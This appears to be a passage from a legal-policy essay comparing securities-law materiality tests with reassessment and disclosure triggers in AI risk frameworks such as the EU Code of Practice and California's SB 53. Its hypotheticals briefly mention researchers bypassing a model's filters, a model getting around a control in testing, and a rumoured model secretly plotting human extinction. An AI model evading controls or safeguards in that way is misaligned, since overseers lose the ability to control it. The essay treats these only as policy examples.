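If a share trades at $20 and there is a 10 percent chance that another company will buy it for $50, the possible gain is $30. The expected gain is 0.10 × $30 = $3, or 15 percent of the share's price. Almost anyone about to sell would want to know about that chance. If the chance were 1 percent, the expected gain would be 30 cents, and lawyers could disagree about whether the news was material. If the buyer would pay only $22, a 10 percent chance would be worth 20 cents.

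Suppose an expected gain of $1 is enough to make the talks material. A $30 gain would then need a probability of only about 3 percent, whereas a $2 gain would need 50 percent. These figures illustrate Friendly's remark. In one case that Blackmun cited, judges found negotiations material even though a merger was still less than probable, because the merger was projected to increase earnings per share very substantially.

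The $1 threshold, however, is invented. Courts rarely do this calculation and have never said how large the result must be to count as material. Neither Waterman, in discussing the mine, nor Blackmun, in discussing mergers, gave a percentage. Blackmun also said in a footnote that the Court was not addressing other kinds of uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Applying the balance to a catastrophe therefore extends it well beyond what the justices considered.

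The test's vagueness causes limited problems in a merger case. The disputed probabilities are usually large enough for people to have some feel for them, and the magnitude has a ceiling because a buyer will pay only so much for a small supplier to the steel industry. The worst AI risks have probabilities too small for people to have that feel, and their magnitude has no similar ceiling.

### Ten thousand deaths

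Suppose a developer's risk report estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its model will enable an attack killing 10,000 people while the model is on the market. The expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01. Researchers then find a way around the model's filters, which raises the best estimate of the chance to one in ten thousand and the expected number of deaths to 1. Is the discovery material?

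One reader may think one expected death is not much for a product that millions of people use, while another may think a hundredfold increase in the chance of a massacre is obviously important. Multiplying probability by magnitude cannot settle this, because it doesn't set a threshold for materiality. It also treats a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths as equivalent to one certain death, though many people consider a single disaster worse than the same number of deaths spread out over time.

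Waterman's phrase "the totality of the company activity" gives judges a scale in financial cases. They can compare a possible mine with everything else the company owns, so a find that would transform a small firm might be trivial for a large one. Deaths have no obvious equivalent scale. A toll of 10,000 is tiny relative to the world's population and can't be meaningfully compared with a company's revenue.

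Returning to the investor's own scale makes the problem worse. Suppose the attack would bankrupt the developer and make its $20 shares worthless. A shareholder can lose at most $20 a share, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the attack is an expected loss of 0.0001 × $20, or a fifth of a cent, per share. By this measure, the discovery that made the massacre a hundred times more likely is negligible. AI policy may be able to borrow the method of weighing probability against magnitude, but clearly not the investor's measure of magnitude.

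### When the probability is uncertain by a factor of a hundred

The example assumed that the developer could tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, which would be extremely difficult in practice. Even if the danger consisted of identical, independent trials, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the chance per trial was below one in ten thousand, and about three million to be as confident that it was below one in a million. Attacks on society are not repeatable trials, so such estimates depend largely on judgment.

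Suppose that after the discovery the experts agree only that the chance is between one in a million and one in ten thousand, or between 0.01 and 1 expected death. If the policy treats 0.2 expected deaths as material, a developer that prefers the low estimate has nothing to report, while a critic who prefers the high one sees an obvious breach. They would agree about the magnitude and the formula and disagree only about the probability, which neither could establish.

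Choosing a value between the two ends of the range does not remove the problem, because there is more than one way to choose it. If the developer averages the two ends, it gets about one in 20,000, or 0.5 expected deaths. If it takes the midpoint in powers of ten, it gets one in 100,000, or 0.1 expected deaths. With the threshold at 0.2, the discovery is material only if the developer uses the average.

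The average is the right choice for anyone who takes expected deaths seriously, but the high estimate almost entirely determines it. Replacing the low estimate of one in a million with one in a billion still gives a result of about 0.5. Someone who believes the high estimate has an even chance of being right must therefore accept a result at least half as large as the one that estimate gives, however low the other estimate is. This gives developers a good reason to report the range of their estimates as well as a central figure. One alarmist on a panel of experts can also have a great deal of influence, so the panel needs to give reasons for the weight it puts on each estimate.

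### The level of a risk and the change in it

"Probability times magnitude" can also cause confusion because it can describe either the level of a risk or the change that new information makes to it. In the merger example, investors may already have suspected a deal and given it a 2 percent chance, which was worth 60 cents a share. News that raises the chance to 10 percent adds only $2.40, since the earlier suspicion was already part of the total mix.

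AI rules use "material" to describe both the level of a risk and a change in it. California's "foreseeable and material risk" refers to the level, while the EU Code's "materially undermined" refers to a change. A risk can be large without being new. The developer may then have been wrong to accept it, but has learned nothing that would call for a reassessment.

The absolute size of a change in probability can be misleading. If 10,000 lives are at stake, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 0.99 expected deaths, and a rise from 1 percent to 1.01 percent adds 1, so the formula gives the two changes nearly equal weight. But the first rise means the earlier estimate was too low by a factor of a hundred, and any argument that depended on that estimate no longer holds. The second hardly changes anyone's view of a risk that was already alarming.

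The proportional change in risk seems more informative for a reassessment trigger than the number of expected deaths added, but it cannot be the only consideration. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion is a thousandfold increase, yet it leaves only 0.00001 expected deaths. A modest change can also matter if it takes the risk past the limit the developer said it would accept.

### Magnitude without a ceiling

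Now suppose the developer receives an anonymous email claiming that its model is secretly preparing to kill everyone on Earth. The email contains no evidence, and the developer puts the chance that it is true at one in a billion. Multiplied by eight billion people, this comes to 8 expected deaths, eight times as many as in the case of the researchers who had bypassed the filters. A developer that followed the formula would set the researchers' work aside to investigate the email. If the magnitude also included all the people who might have lived in the future, almost any rumour of human extinction would be material, and reports would fill with the trivial information that the Supreme Court wanted to keep out.

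Moore saw a milder form of this problem in 1968. He pointed to large drug companies, where thousands of scientists look for cures and many ordinary laboratory results carry some small chance of an enormous success. He thought it absurd to expect companies to announce such results daily. Waterman replied to this kind of worry that materiality does not require immediate publication. The managers could keep the core secret for a good business reason as long as they did not trade on it. That answers Moore's worry, but it does little to help a developer whose policy requires a full reassessment whenever something is material.

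One remedy is to cap the magnitude, for example by treating every death toll above a million alike. This limits the product of probability and magnitude, but it treats the death of everyone as no worse than the death of a million people. Another is to ignore any probability below a floor, such as one in 100,000, but the result then depends on how the developer divides up its risks. Ten separate methods of attack might each have a one-in-200,000 chance of success and fall below the floor, although the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 20,000.

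A better remedy is to require evidence before multiplying probability by magnitude. The email would fail the Zicam test of source, content and context. Someone could have sent it just as easily whether or not the model was planning anything, so it should hardly change the developer's estimate. Nobody can measure a rise of one in a billion, even though the formula counts it as 8 more expected deaths, and it is probably insignificant relative to the risk of extinction the developer already assumed. The bypass is different because other people can reproduce it.

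### Requiring a minimum likelihood

Some rules make likelihood a separate requirement instead of balancing it against the size of the event. The SEC has such a rule for management's discussion and analysis, a section that US public companies must include in their annual reports, where managers describe known trends and uncertainties that could affect the business. In a 1989 release, the SEC told managers to ask first whether a known uncertainty is reasonably likely to materialise. If they conclude that it is not, they need not disclose it. If they cannot reach that conclusion, they must assume that it will happen, and disclose it unless they determine that a material effect is not reasonably likely. The SEC also said in that release that the balance from *Basic* does not apply to this section. It kept the two steps when it amended the rule in 2020 and used "reasonably likely" as the threshold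 throughout. The phrase means something less than "more likely than not", but the SEC has never attached a percentage to it.

A one-in-ten-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths would fail the first step, the likelihood test. Managers consider the size of the effect only if an event passes that test, so the same chance of ten million deaths would also fail. The hundredfold uncertainty about the probability would not change this, because even the highest estimate is far from reasonably likely.

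The second step is more useful for dangers that nobody understands yet. Suppose a developer gives its model a new ability to act on its own, and informed estimates of the chance of a serious accident run from almost zero to 20 percent. The developer could not honestly say that an accident was not reasonably likely, so it would have to assess the consequences as if one were going to happen. Its ignorance would count against it and give it a reason to find out more, whereas under the balance it could choose a convenient probability.

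The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed more directly whether the test balances probability against magnitude or requires a minimum likelihood. According to Mondaq's *Case Update*, the chairman of Daimler's management board began to consider early retirement after the company's annual meeting in April 2005. An investor, Markus Geltl, claimed he lost money because Daimler was late in telling the market. European law required companies to disclose inside information, which had to be "precise", and information about a future event was precise only if people could reasonably expect the event to occur. The judges had to decide how likely the event needed to be, and whether a larger effect on the share price could make up for a lower probability.

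In June 2012 the court held that there must be "a realistic prospect" that an event will occur, however large its effect on prices would be (judgment quoted in Corporate Law and Governance, 2012, a legal blog). Fieldfisher's *Inside information the disclosure of intermediate steps*, a law firm's commentary, explains that this standard excludes implausible events but does not require a high probability. It also notes that the German version of the law referred to "sufficient probability". That wording could have allowed a lower probability for events with larger effects, since what is sufficient may depend on the stakes.

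Europe treats magnitude as a separate requirement. Chambers' *Does an email regarding an insider list and a trading ban amount* quotes the current definition, under which inside information must also be likely to have a significant effect on prices. An event has to pass both tests, and a strong result on one does not make up for failing the other. The anonymous email about extinction would immediately fail the likelihood test. The chance of a massacre would probably fail it too, because one in ten thousand is hard to describe as a realistic prospect.

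Ignoring an event's size until the event is a realistic prospect is a defensible rule for investors. It is more predictable than weighing probability against size, and a shareholder who never hears about a one-in-ten-thousand danger loses very little on average. The rule suits catastrophic risk badly, since people worry about remote catastrophes because of their size. A policy on AI catastrophes that adopted this rule would exclude many of the cases it was written to cover.

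Another part of the Daimler ruling is more promising. The judges held that when an event results from a drawn-out process, steps that have already occurred can themselves be precise information, as INspiRE Jean-Monnet-Centre of Excellence's *Case Law* explains. A chairman's steps towards leaving could therefore count as precise information before his departure was settled.

A successful bypass of a model's filters has likewise already happened, and a developer can confirm it without forecasting an attack. The developer would still have to decide how important the bypass is. Much of its importance comes from the attack it might make possible, so the developer would have to consider both the small probability of that attack and the large number of deaths it could cause.

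## When does material information create a duty to speak or to reassess?

If a developer decides that a bypass of its filters is material, it has to act only if a separate rule attaches a duty to material facts. United States fraud law imposes a duty to disclose them only in certain circumstances, so a company can often withhold a material fact. In the European Union and Canada, a company must announce some new facts even if it has never mentioned the subject. The reassessment triggers in AI policies are closer to the European and Canadian rules.

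### Silence and half-truths

The shareholders who sued Basic had a case because the company denied its merger talks. They probably would not have had one if it had declined to comment, since Justice Blackmun wrote in a footnote that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless there is a duty to disclose. Insiders have such a duty before they trade, and companies have one when their regular reports are due. The SEC also sets deadlines for disclosing a few kinds of event, such as four business days for a cyberattack that the company has judged material.

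The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company that allegedly had a duty to disclose information and said nothing. Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored heavy fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping regulator adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that the SEC's rule on known trends and uncertainties required Macquarie to disclose the cap, and that failing to do so was enough for a fraud claim.

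The justices unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids an omission only if it makes "statements made" misleading. Justice Sotomayor concluded that this wording covers half-truths, which are true statements that leave out a critical qualification, but not pure omissions, in which a company says nothing. A developer tells a half-truth if it reports that its model failed nineteen tests of bioweapons knowledge but leaves out a twentieth that the model passed, whereas never mentioning the tests would be a pure omission.

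Moab and the federal government had argued that investors know companies must report such trends and therefore take silence to mean there is nothing to report. This is a plausible account of how people read company reports. Sotomayor answered it mainly by pointing to the wording of the rule, which covers an omission only if it makes a statement misleading.

The argument is at least as plausible for AI risk reports. If a developer has promised to update its report whenever the justification is materially undermined, readers will take silence to mean that the justification still holds. A law modelled on Rule 10b-5(b) would probably not cover that silence, so someone needs the power to enforce the duty to update directly. Under securities law, the SEC can still punish companies that break its reporting rules, and section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving a required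 material fact out of a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

### Facebook's hypothetical risk

Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach* points out that the justices did not explain in *Macquarie* when a half-truth becomes misleading. They had a chance to later that year, in a case about "risk factors", the section of an annual report where a company warns of events that could harm its business.

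Facebook's report for 2016 warned that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed" if outside developers had poor security practices. Something similar had already happened. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge professor, had made a personality quiz that collected data about the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and about their friends. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that he had sold some of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data, and the firm said it had. In March 2018 newspapers reported that this was untrue, and Facebook's shares fell nearly 7 percent on the next trading day.

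Facebook's lawyers argued that a risk is a possibility of future harm, so a warning about what "could" happen implies nothing about the past (Lipshutz, Meeks and colleagues, in *Brief for the Petitioners*). They added that the opposite view would lead companies to pad their reports with warnings. The Ninth Circuit majority held in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) that the shareholders had adequately alleged that some risk statements were false, though one judge agreed with Facebook about how investors read such warnings. The majority said that presenting the misuse as "purely hypothetical" could mislead investors "even if the magnitude of the ensuing harm was still unknown" (quoted in The D&O Diary, *U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Facebook Case Saying Writ Improvidently Granted*, 2024).

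Both sides have a point, because what "could" implies depends on the event. A warning that storms could damage a company's warehouses does not suggest that no storm ever has. But if an event is unusual and would embarrass the company, readers tend to infer from the same wording that it has not happened. A risk report saying that attackers "may" find a way around a model's filters is therefore misleading if the developer has already confirmed a working method.

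The Supreme Court agreed in June 2024 to hear Facebook's appeal. Facebook's petition, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), described a three-way split among the appeals courts. One did not require companies to disclose that a risk had already materialised, six required it if the company knew the event would harm its business, and the Ninth Circuit went further. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that a warning can mislead even when harm to the business is not nearly certain. The justices heard the case on 6 November and dismissed it on 22 November "as improvidently granted", meaning they should not have taken it. They gave no reasons and did not rule on risk warnings, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands and the split remains.

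The case then went back to the trial judge, who in February 2026 allowed the claims based on Kogan's original sale to proceed, without deciding whether Facebook had committed fraud (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Facebook had argued that the press had already told investors about the sale. The judge found that most of the articles it cited mentioned the data collection only in passing, and that Facebook itself had only promised to investigate. Outside information has to reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to offset the misleading impression. By that standard, a forum post about a bypass would not excuse a developer whose own report implied that there had been none.

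### Statements that become untrue

Facebook's warning was allegedly misleading when the company published it. American courts disagree more about statements a company believed at the time and later finds to be wrong or out of date. They generally accept a duty to correct, which applies when new information shows that a statement about past or present facts was false from the start. They disagree about a duty to update, which would apply when later events make misleading a statement that was accurate when made.

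In a 1995 case against the engine maker Cummins, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, accepted a duty to correct statements that were false when made but refused to recognise a duty to update forecasts. It reasoned that the rule against fraud concerns whether a statement was false when the company made it. Two years later the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, allowed a claim against Quaker Oats to proceed. The company had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry, and investors said it kept quiet while planning to buy the drinks maker Snapple, a purchase that would push its debt well above the guideline.

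A developer's risk report can go wrong in both ways. If the developer finds that a software fault made its model fail a test, the reported score was wrong from the start, which resembles a case for correction. If the developer later gives the model a new tool that lets it pass, the original score was accurate, but nobody should still rely on it. Measure 7.6 of the EU Code covers both situations because its test is whether the justification still holds, regardless of whether it was sound when written. A reassessment trigger is therefore largely a written duty to update. The disagreement among American judges is a good reason to write the duty down rather than hope a court will infer it from a ban on misleading statements.

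### When new information starts the duty

Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information that directly concerns them "as soon as possible". A company may delay if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the delay would not leave a false impression. Since 5 June 2026, the last condition has required that the information not contrast with the company's latest public communication on the same matter.

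The same reform changed the rule for drawn-out processes. Previously, an intermediate step, such as an early move by Daimler's chairman towards retirement, could require an announcement. Now a company has to publish only the final event. The earlier steps can still be inside information, so insiders must not trade on them and the company must keep them confidential. This is sensible for mergers and resignations, where early news often turns out to be wrong and investors can wait for the final event. It would be a poor model for AI risk, because the final event might be an accident, and a reassessment is useful only if it starts during the earlier steps, such as when a model first gets around a control in testing.

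Under Ontario's Securities Act, companies can generally save material facts for their regular reports, but they must disclose a material change immediately and file a report on it within 10 days (Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada rejects narrow interpretation*, 2025). A material fact describes the company at one moment, while identifying a material change requires comparing two moments (Lenczner Slaght, 2025). The Act defines a material change as one "in the business, operations or capital" of the company that would reasonably be expected to affect its share price significantly (Fogler, Rubinoff's *Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies "Material Change"*, 2025). The change must be internal to the company, whereas a material fact can concern anything, including politics or the economy (Mondaq's *The Supreme Court of Canada Speaks to What Constitutes a Material Change*).

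The Supreme Court of Canada examined this distinction in *Lundin Mining Corp. v. Markowich*, decided on 28 November 2025. On 25 October 2017, Lundin detected instability in a wall of its open-pit copper mine in Chile. Six days later, a rockslide brought down 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes of waste, according to the law firm Davies. Lundin had to slow its operations and cut its production forecast for the following year, but it did not tell investors until about a month later, in a scheduled update. Its share price fell 16 percent the next day. An investor who had bought shares in the meantime asked for permission to sue, which Ontario requires for such claims.

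The first judge refused permission to sue because he saw no reasonable possibility that either event was a "change". According to Davis in *A Material Decision Without a Material Change*, he had relied on restrictive dictionary definitions. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that his reading was too narrow. Justice Jamal wrote for the majority that legislators had left "change" and "operations" undefined so that the law would suit many industries, and that the instability and rockslide had affected Lundin's operations and its forecast. The investor could therefore sue. The court did not decide whether Lundin had broken the law, because the permission stage only screens out weak claims.

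Canadian Mining Journal's *Lundin mining verdict* describes how the majority separated two questions that the first judge had combined. The first is whether there has been any change, which need not be large. The second is whether a reasonable investor would expect the change to affect the shares' value significantly. The court also declined to defer to managers' business judgment on these questions.

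The two steps would improve an AI clause, because a developer would have to record every change before dismissing any as immaterial. Limiting the clause to internal changes would not improve it. Canada adopted that limit so that companies would not have to continually interpret outside events for the market, and investors can read the news themselves. But when outside researchers show that a standard test badly underestimates what models can do, the developer knows far better than the public how much its safety argument depended on that test. The EU Code rightly includes such developments among the grounds for an update.

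### What a reassessment trigger has to add

A reassessment trigger, like the European and Canadian rules, applies because something has happened, whether or not the developer has said anything misleading. But a mining company that has had a rockslide already has the information it must announce, while a developer that learns of a bypass may not know whether its safety argument still holds. The purpose of the reassessment is to find out. If the duty began only once the argument had clearly failed, the developer would not be obliged to do the investigation needed to discover the failure.

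The EU Code partly avoids this problem because "reasonable grounds to believe" are enough to start the duty. The developer has to act before it is sure, even though its grounds may turn out to be mistaken.

The deadline is weaker, because it gives the signatory "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds. Samwald and colleagues set much more exact deadlines for serious incidents. A signatory must make an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The deadlines differ because repeating a risk assessment takes much longer than reporting a known event, and a short deadline could produce a careless assessment.

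That reason justifies flexibility about when the developer finishes a reassessment, but not about when it starts. The incident rules handle this better, requiring the signatory to follow its initial report with updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A reassessment clause could likewise give the developer a few days to notify the AI Office that it has grounds for concern, require regular progress reports, and let the completion date depend on the problem. The notice could be confidential, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers.

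Any deadline that runs from awareness also depends on whose awareness counts. A signatory is a company, and the Code has no rule on which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. The Facebook case shows that this can affect whether a claim survives. In March 2017 a spokesman told a reporter that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. The shareholders argued that he would have found some evidence if he had asked what the investigators knew. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim because they had not adequately alleged that he meant to deceive or was deliberately reckless.

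The speaker's state of mind matters in fraud law because fraud law punishes dishonesty. A reassessment trigger has a different purpose, so a security engineer's discovery should count even if nobody has told the executive who signs the risk report. Counting every employee's knowledge would go too far, since a salesperson might read about a bypass and not recognise its importance. A more workable rule would start the reassessment period when the information reaches anyone whose job includes testing the model, handling reports of misuse or managing its risks. A developer could then not postpone the deadline by leaving a warning unread in its reporting inbox.

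Even this rule would reward a developer for not looking. American fraud law partly addresses this problem with its test for deliberate recklessness, which the judge in the Facebook case quoted. People can meet that test if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that they were misstating or omitting material facts, and failed to obtain those facts although they could have done so "without extraordinary effort". But the test applies only to someone who has made a statement and had some initial grounds for suspicion.

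The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories, under Measure 3.5, to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. The suggested methods include rewards for people who report flaws, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including those with the fewest safety protections. A developer generally cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, which also makes it hard for the developer to claim later that it did not know. The duty to provide access lapses if the developer itself considers the model "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. If the developer is wrong, the evaluators who might have caught the mistake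 may never get access to the model.

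## Would a court read "material" in an AI law as securities law does?

An American court would probably read the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements in California's AI law, SB 53, much as judges read securities law. It would have weaker reasons to do so for the law's other uses of "material". But the securities-law test, based on what matters to investors, is one version of an older and broader rule that a fact is material if it would matter to somebody's decision. That rule can apply to AI risk even when no investor is involved.

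In June, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) surveyed the new state laws and the litigation around them. It discusses a court challenge to another California AI law, on training data, but no ruling on what "material" means in SB 53. The argument therefore depends mainly on SB 53's wording and on older cases.

### The presumption about borrowed terms

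When legislators use a term that already has a settled legal meaning, American courts presume that they meant to adopt it. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption to the word "material". The government had sued in 1982 to revoke Juozas Kungys's citizenship, partly because he had lied about his date and place of birth. The statute covered concealment of "a material fact" but did not define the phrase. Justice Scalia wrote that lawyers had used the word for centuries to define perjury, and that the jurist William Blackstone had excluded lies about "some trifling collateral circumstance". The justices saw no reason to invent a new meaning for immigration cases.

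In *Neder v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal mail fraud statute of 1872 applies only to material deceptions. The statute does not mention materiality, but the Court presumed that Congress had used "fraud" in its settled legal meaning, which already included that limit.

SB 53's clause on false statements fits the presumption well, and it is the use of "material" that best supports borrowing the securities-law meaning. Like the older laws, it prohibits misleading an audience, and its wording is close to that of Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. According to Pao and colleagues, New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly forbids developers from making materially false or misleading reports to the state.

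The presumption, however, is a federal rule about what Congress meant. Californian judges would apply their own state's rules of interpretation, though they may well reason similarly. The presumption also does not apply to every phrase about falsehood. In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to add a materiality requirement to a statute that simply banned knowingly false statements to federally insured banks. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court repeated that the presumption extends only as far as a term's meaning is settled. Courts agree that a "material" fact must matter to a decision, but they have never agreed that the person deciding must be an investor.

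### The same test with different readers

In *Kungys* the justices held that a false statement to an official body is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the body's decision. The government did not have to prove that the statement had changed the outcome. It did not even have to prove that the truth would probably have led to an investigation, or that an investigation would probably have uncovered something disqualifying. Scalia thought it made little difference whether the chances of those two steps were 100 and 20 percent or 30 and 30 percent, which gives only a 9 percent chance of both happening.

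Under this test, a deliberate lie can still be immaterial. Scalia and two other justices concluded that Kungys's lie about his date and place of birth was immaterial on the evidence so far, because nobody had shown that the truth would predictably have revealed anything about his right to citizenship.

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) applied the same idea to fraudulent claims for government payment. Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016) recounts that a girl died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that the clinic had employed unlicensed and unsupervised staff. They sued the clinic's owner under the False Claims Act, which punishes such claims. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "under any understanding of the concept", materiality depends on the effect on the "likely or actual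 behavior" of the recipient of the false statement.

The justices also quoted a standard summary of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. It treats a matter as material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. This is almost the reasonable-investor test with the investor removed. Each branch of the law specifies a reader and a decision:

| Area of law | Reader | Decision |
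|---|---|---|
| Shareholder voting | Reasonable shareholder | How to vote |
| Securities fraud | Reasonable investor | Whether to buy or sell |
| Citizenship | Immigration service | Whether the applicant qualifies |
| Claims for public money | Government body that pays | Whether to pay |
| Fraud in general | Reasonable person | Whether to go ahead with the transaction |

A court applying SB 53 would again have to specify a reader and a decision, and the developer's shareholders would be a poor choice of reader. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that developers' reports should inform "the government and the public". It also provided that a loss of equity value does not count as property damage, so a collapse in a developer's share price could not amount to the billion-dollar loss in the definition of catastrophic risk.

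Unlike the reasonable-investor test, the summary of tort law also treats a fact as material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular recipient considers it important, even though a reasonable person would not. If state officials told a developer that they relied on an obscure test, a false score on that test could be material even if most experts ignored it.

These cases leave some doubt about how much a fact has to matter. In the 1976 shareholder case, the Supreme Court chose "would" over "might". The other half of the *Kungys* formula, "capable of influencing", sounds closer to "might". Yet the Court used the same formula in *Escobar*, where it called the standard "demanding" and excluded minor breaches. The government had argued that if a health contract required American staplers, and so allowed it to refuse payment for a breach, a contractor could be liable for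 concealing its use of foreign ones. The Court rejected that view.

A judge could therefore give "material" in SB 53 its core securities-law meaning and still have to choose a threshold. The main argument for a high threshold is that a low one could bury readers in trivia. That argument is less persuasive when a developer has published a false test score, because the developer can avoid liability by publishing the correct score.

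Mann (2016), in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, reads *Escobar* as requiring a falsehood so serious that the government would actually withhold payment. That is somewhat stricter than the opinion's phrase "likely or actual behavior". But the justices did give great weight to the government's conduct, writing that if it knows about a particular violation and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the violation is immaterial. Copying this rule for AI would be dangerous, because an understaffed regulator that let faulty risk reports pass for several years would be creating evidence that the faults did not matter.

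### Words with different ancestors

The case for borrowing the securities-law meaning is weaker for "material modification." The phrase describes an edit to a framework rather than a deception, and it is less clear whose decision the edit should influence. The closest legal analogue is probably the material alteration of a contract, which changes the parties' rights or duties. A court could still ask whether the edit would matter to someone who relied on the old text. That test would suit a transparency law, but the fraud cases don't require it.

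SB 53 also uses "material" in a purely technical way. To decide whether a model has passed the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, a developer must count the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" to an earlier model. This provision only requires a calculation, so there is no reader by whose standards to judge what is material. Judges usually presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, but the meaning shared by SB 53's uses of "material" is little more than "important".

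There is no case for borrowing the securities-law meaning for "materially contribute", the phrase that links a model to deaths or damage. This phrase belongs to the law of causation and concerns how large a part the model played in causing the harm, which does not depend on anyone's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts it with another causation phrase in the New York bill as it stood in 2025, which required the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm.

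The origin of "material risk" is less clear. Securities lawyers use the phrase for dangers that would matter to an investor. But SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and foreseeability is a familiar idea from negligence law, where people have to guard against dangers they could have foreseen. The case for borrowing the securities-law meaning is therefore weak.

The choice of reading affects which dangers the law covers. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model will help kill 60 people, and the same chance that it will help kill a million. A court that borrowed probability-magnitude balancing could call the second risk material and the first immaterial. If "material" meant only "likely enough", the court would have to treat both risks the same way. The "likely enough" reading seems more natural, because the definition deals with the size of the harm separately.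 But "more than 50 people" is only a minimum, so the wording leaves room for a court to require less likelihood as the possible death toll rises. Balancing would also suit a law about catastrophes much better.

### What the legislators said

The legislative history gives little support for borrowing the securities-law meaning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 11 September 2025, names three inspirations for the bill: SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor had vetoed the year before; the EU's AI Act; and a report by an expert group that the governor convened after the veto. The analysis does not identify securities law as the source of "material". It compares AI developers to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer, and the people those companies misled were smokers and the wider public.

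One committee's analysis is only part of a bill's history, and its silence proves little. Legislators rarely explain familiar legal words, which is why courts need a presumption about them. The silence therefore hardly weakens the argument about false statements, which the wording supports anyway. It weakens the argument about "material risk" more, because that argument depended partly on the history.

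Three trade groups asked for enforcement to focus on "material failures to comply" with the law instead of "technical paperwork errors", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law contains no such limit, so a large developer can face a penalty for any failure to comply with its framework, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The omission does not show that legislators considered and rejected the limit, since the groups were responding to amendments made only six days before the hearing.

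The California Legislature instructed judges to construe the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes. Since those purposes include alerting the public to serious risks, a judge who is unsure whether a danger is "material" has a reason to find that it is. But the instruction does not specify how probable a danger must be, and a developer could cite other purposes, such as sparing smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. The developer could also point out that legislators weakened the bill by removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

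### The European route to a similar answer

The American presumption would have no role in interpreting the EU Code. European securities law would not be an obvious source for the meaning of "material" either, because its rules depend on "inside information" and a "significant effect" on prices, as the Daimler case illustrated. The Code is also voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A court could therefore agree with a developer that its justification had not been "materially undermined" under the Code and still find that it had broken the Act.

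The drafters included a recital that ties the interpretation of every commitment to the Code's purpose. Interpretations must also be consistent with any guidance from the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues consider purpose particularly important because AI is developing so fast. Under a purpose-based reading, new information would materially undermine a justification if it could realistically change the conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. This test is close to the core of the American rule, since both depend on whether a fact matters to a decision.

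Other recitals affect how low the threshold should be. One invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which favours reassessing on incomplete evidence. Another says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. A developer could rely on the second recital to dismiss small changes.

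The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which resembles the balance that American judges use for mergers. Under the Code, one ground for reassessing a framework is that a model's systemic risks "have changed or are likely to change materially". "Risks" there presumably has the Act's meaning, since the Code exists to show compliance with the Act, so an increase in either probability or severity could count. One could still infer that Samwald and colleagues deliberately left the definition out of the reassessment triggers, since they invoke it only for doubts about the appendix on types of risk. Even if it applies, the definition shows what has to change but not by how much. It is also less useful for clauses about tests or capabilities, where "materially" does not describe a risk.

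### When a developer's own document becomes enforceable

Before California's SB 53, a frontier AI framework was largely a voluntary promise. The law now requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A court may therefore have to interpret a word, such as "material", that a company chose for its own framework.

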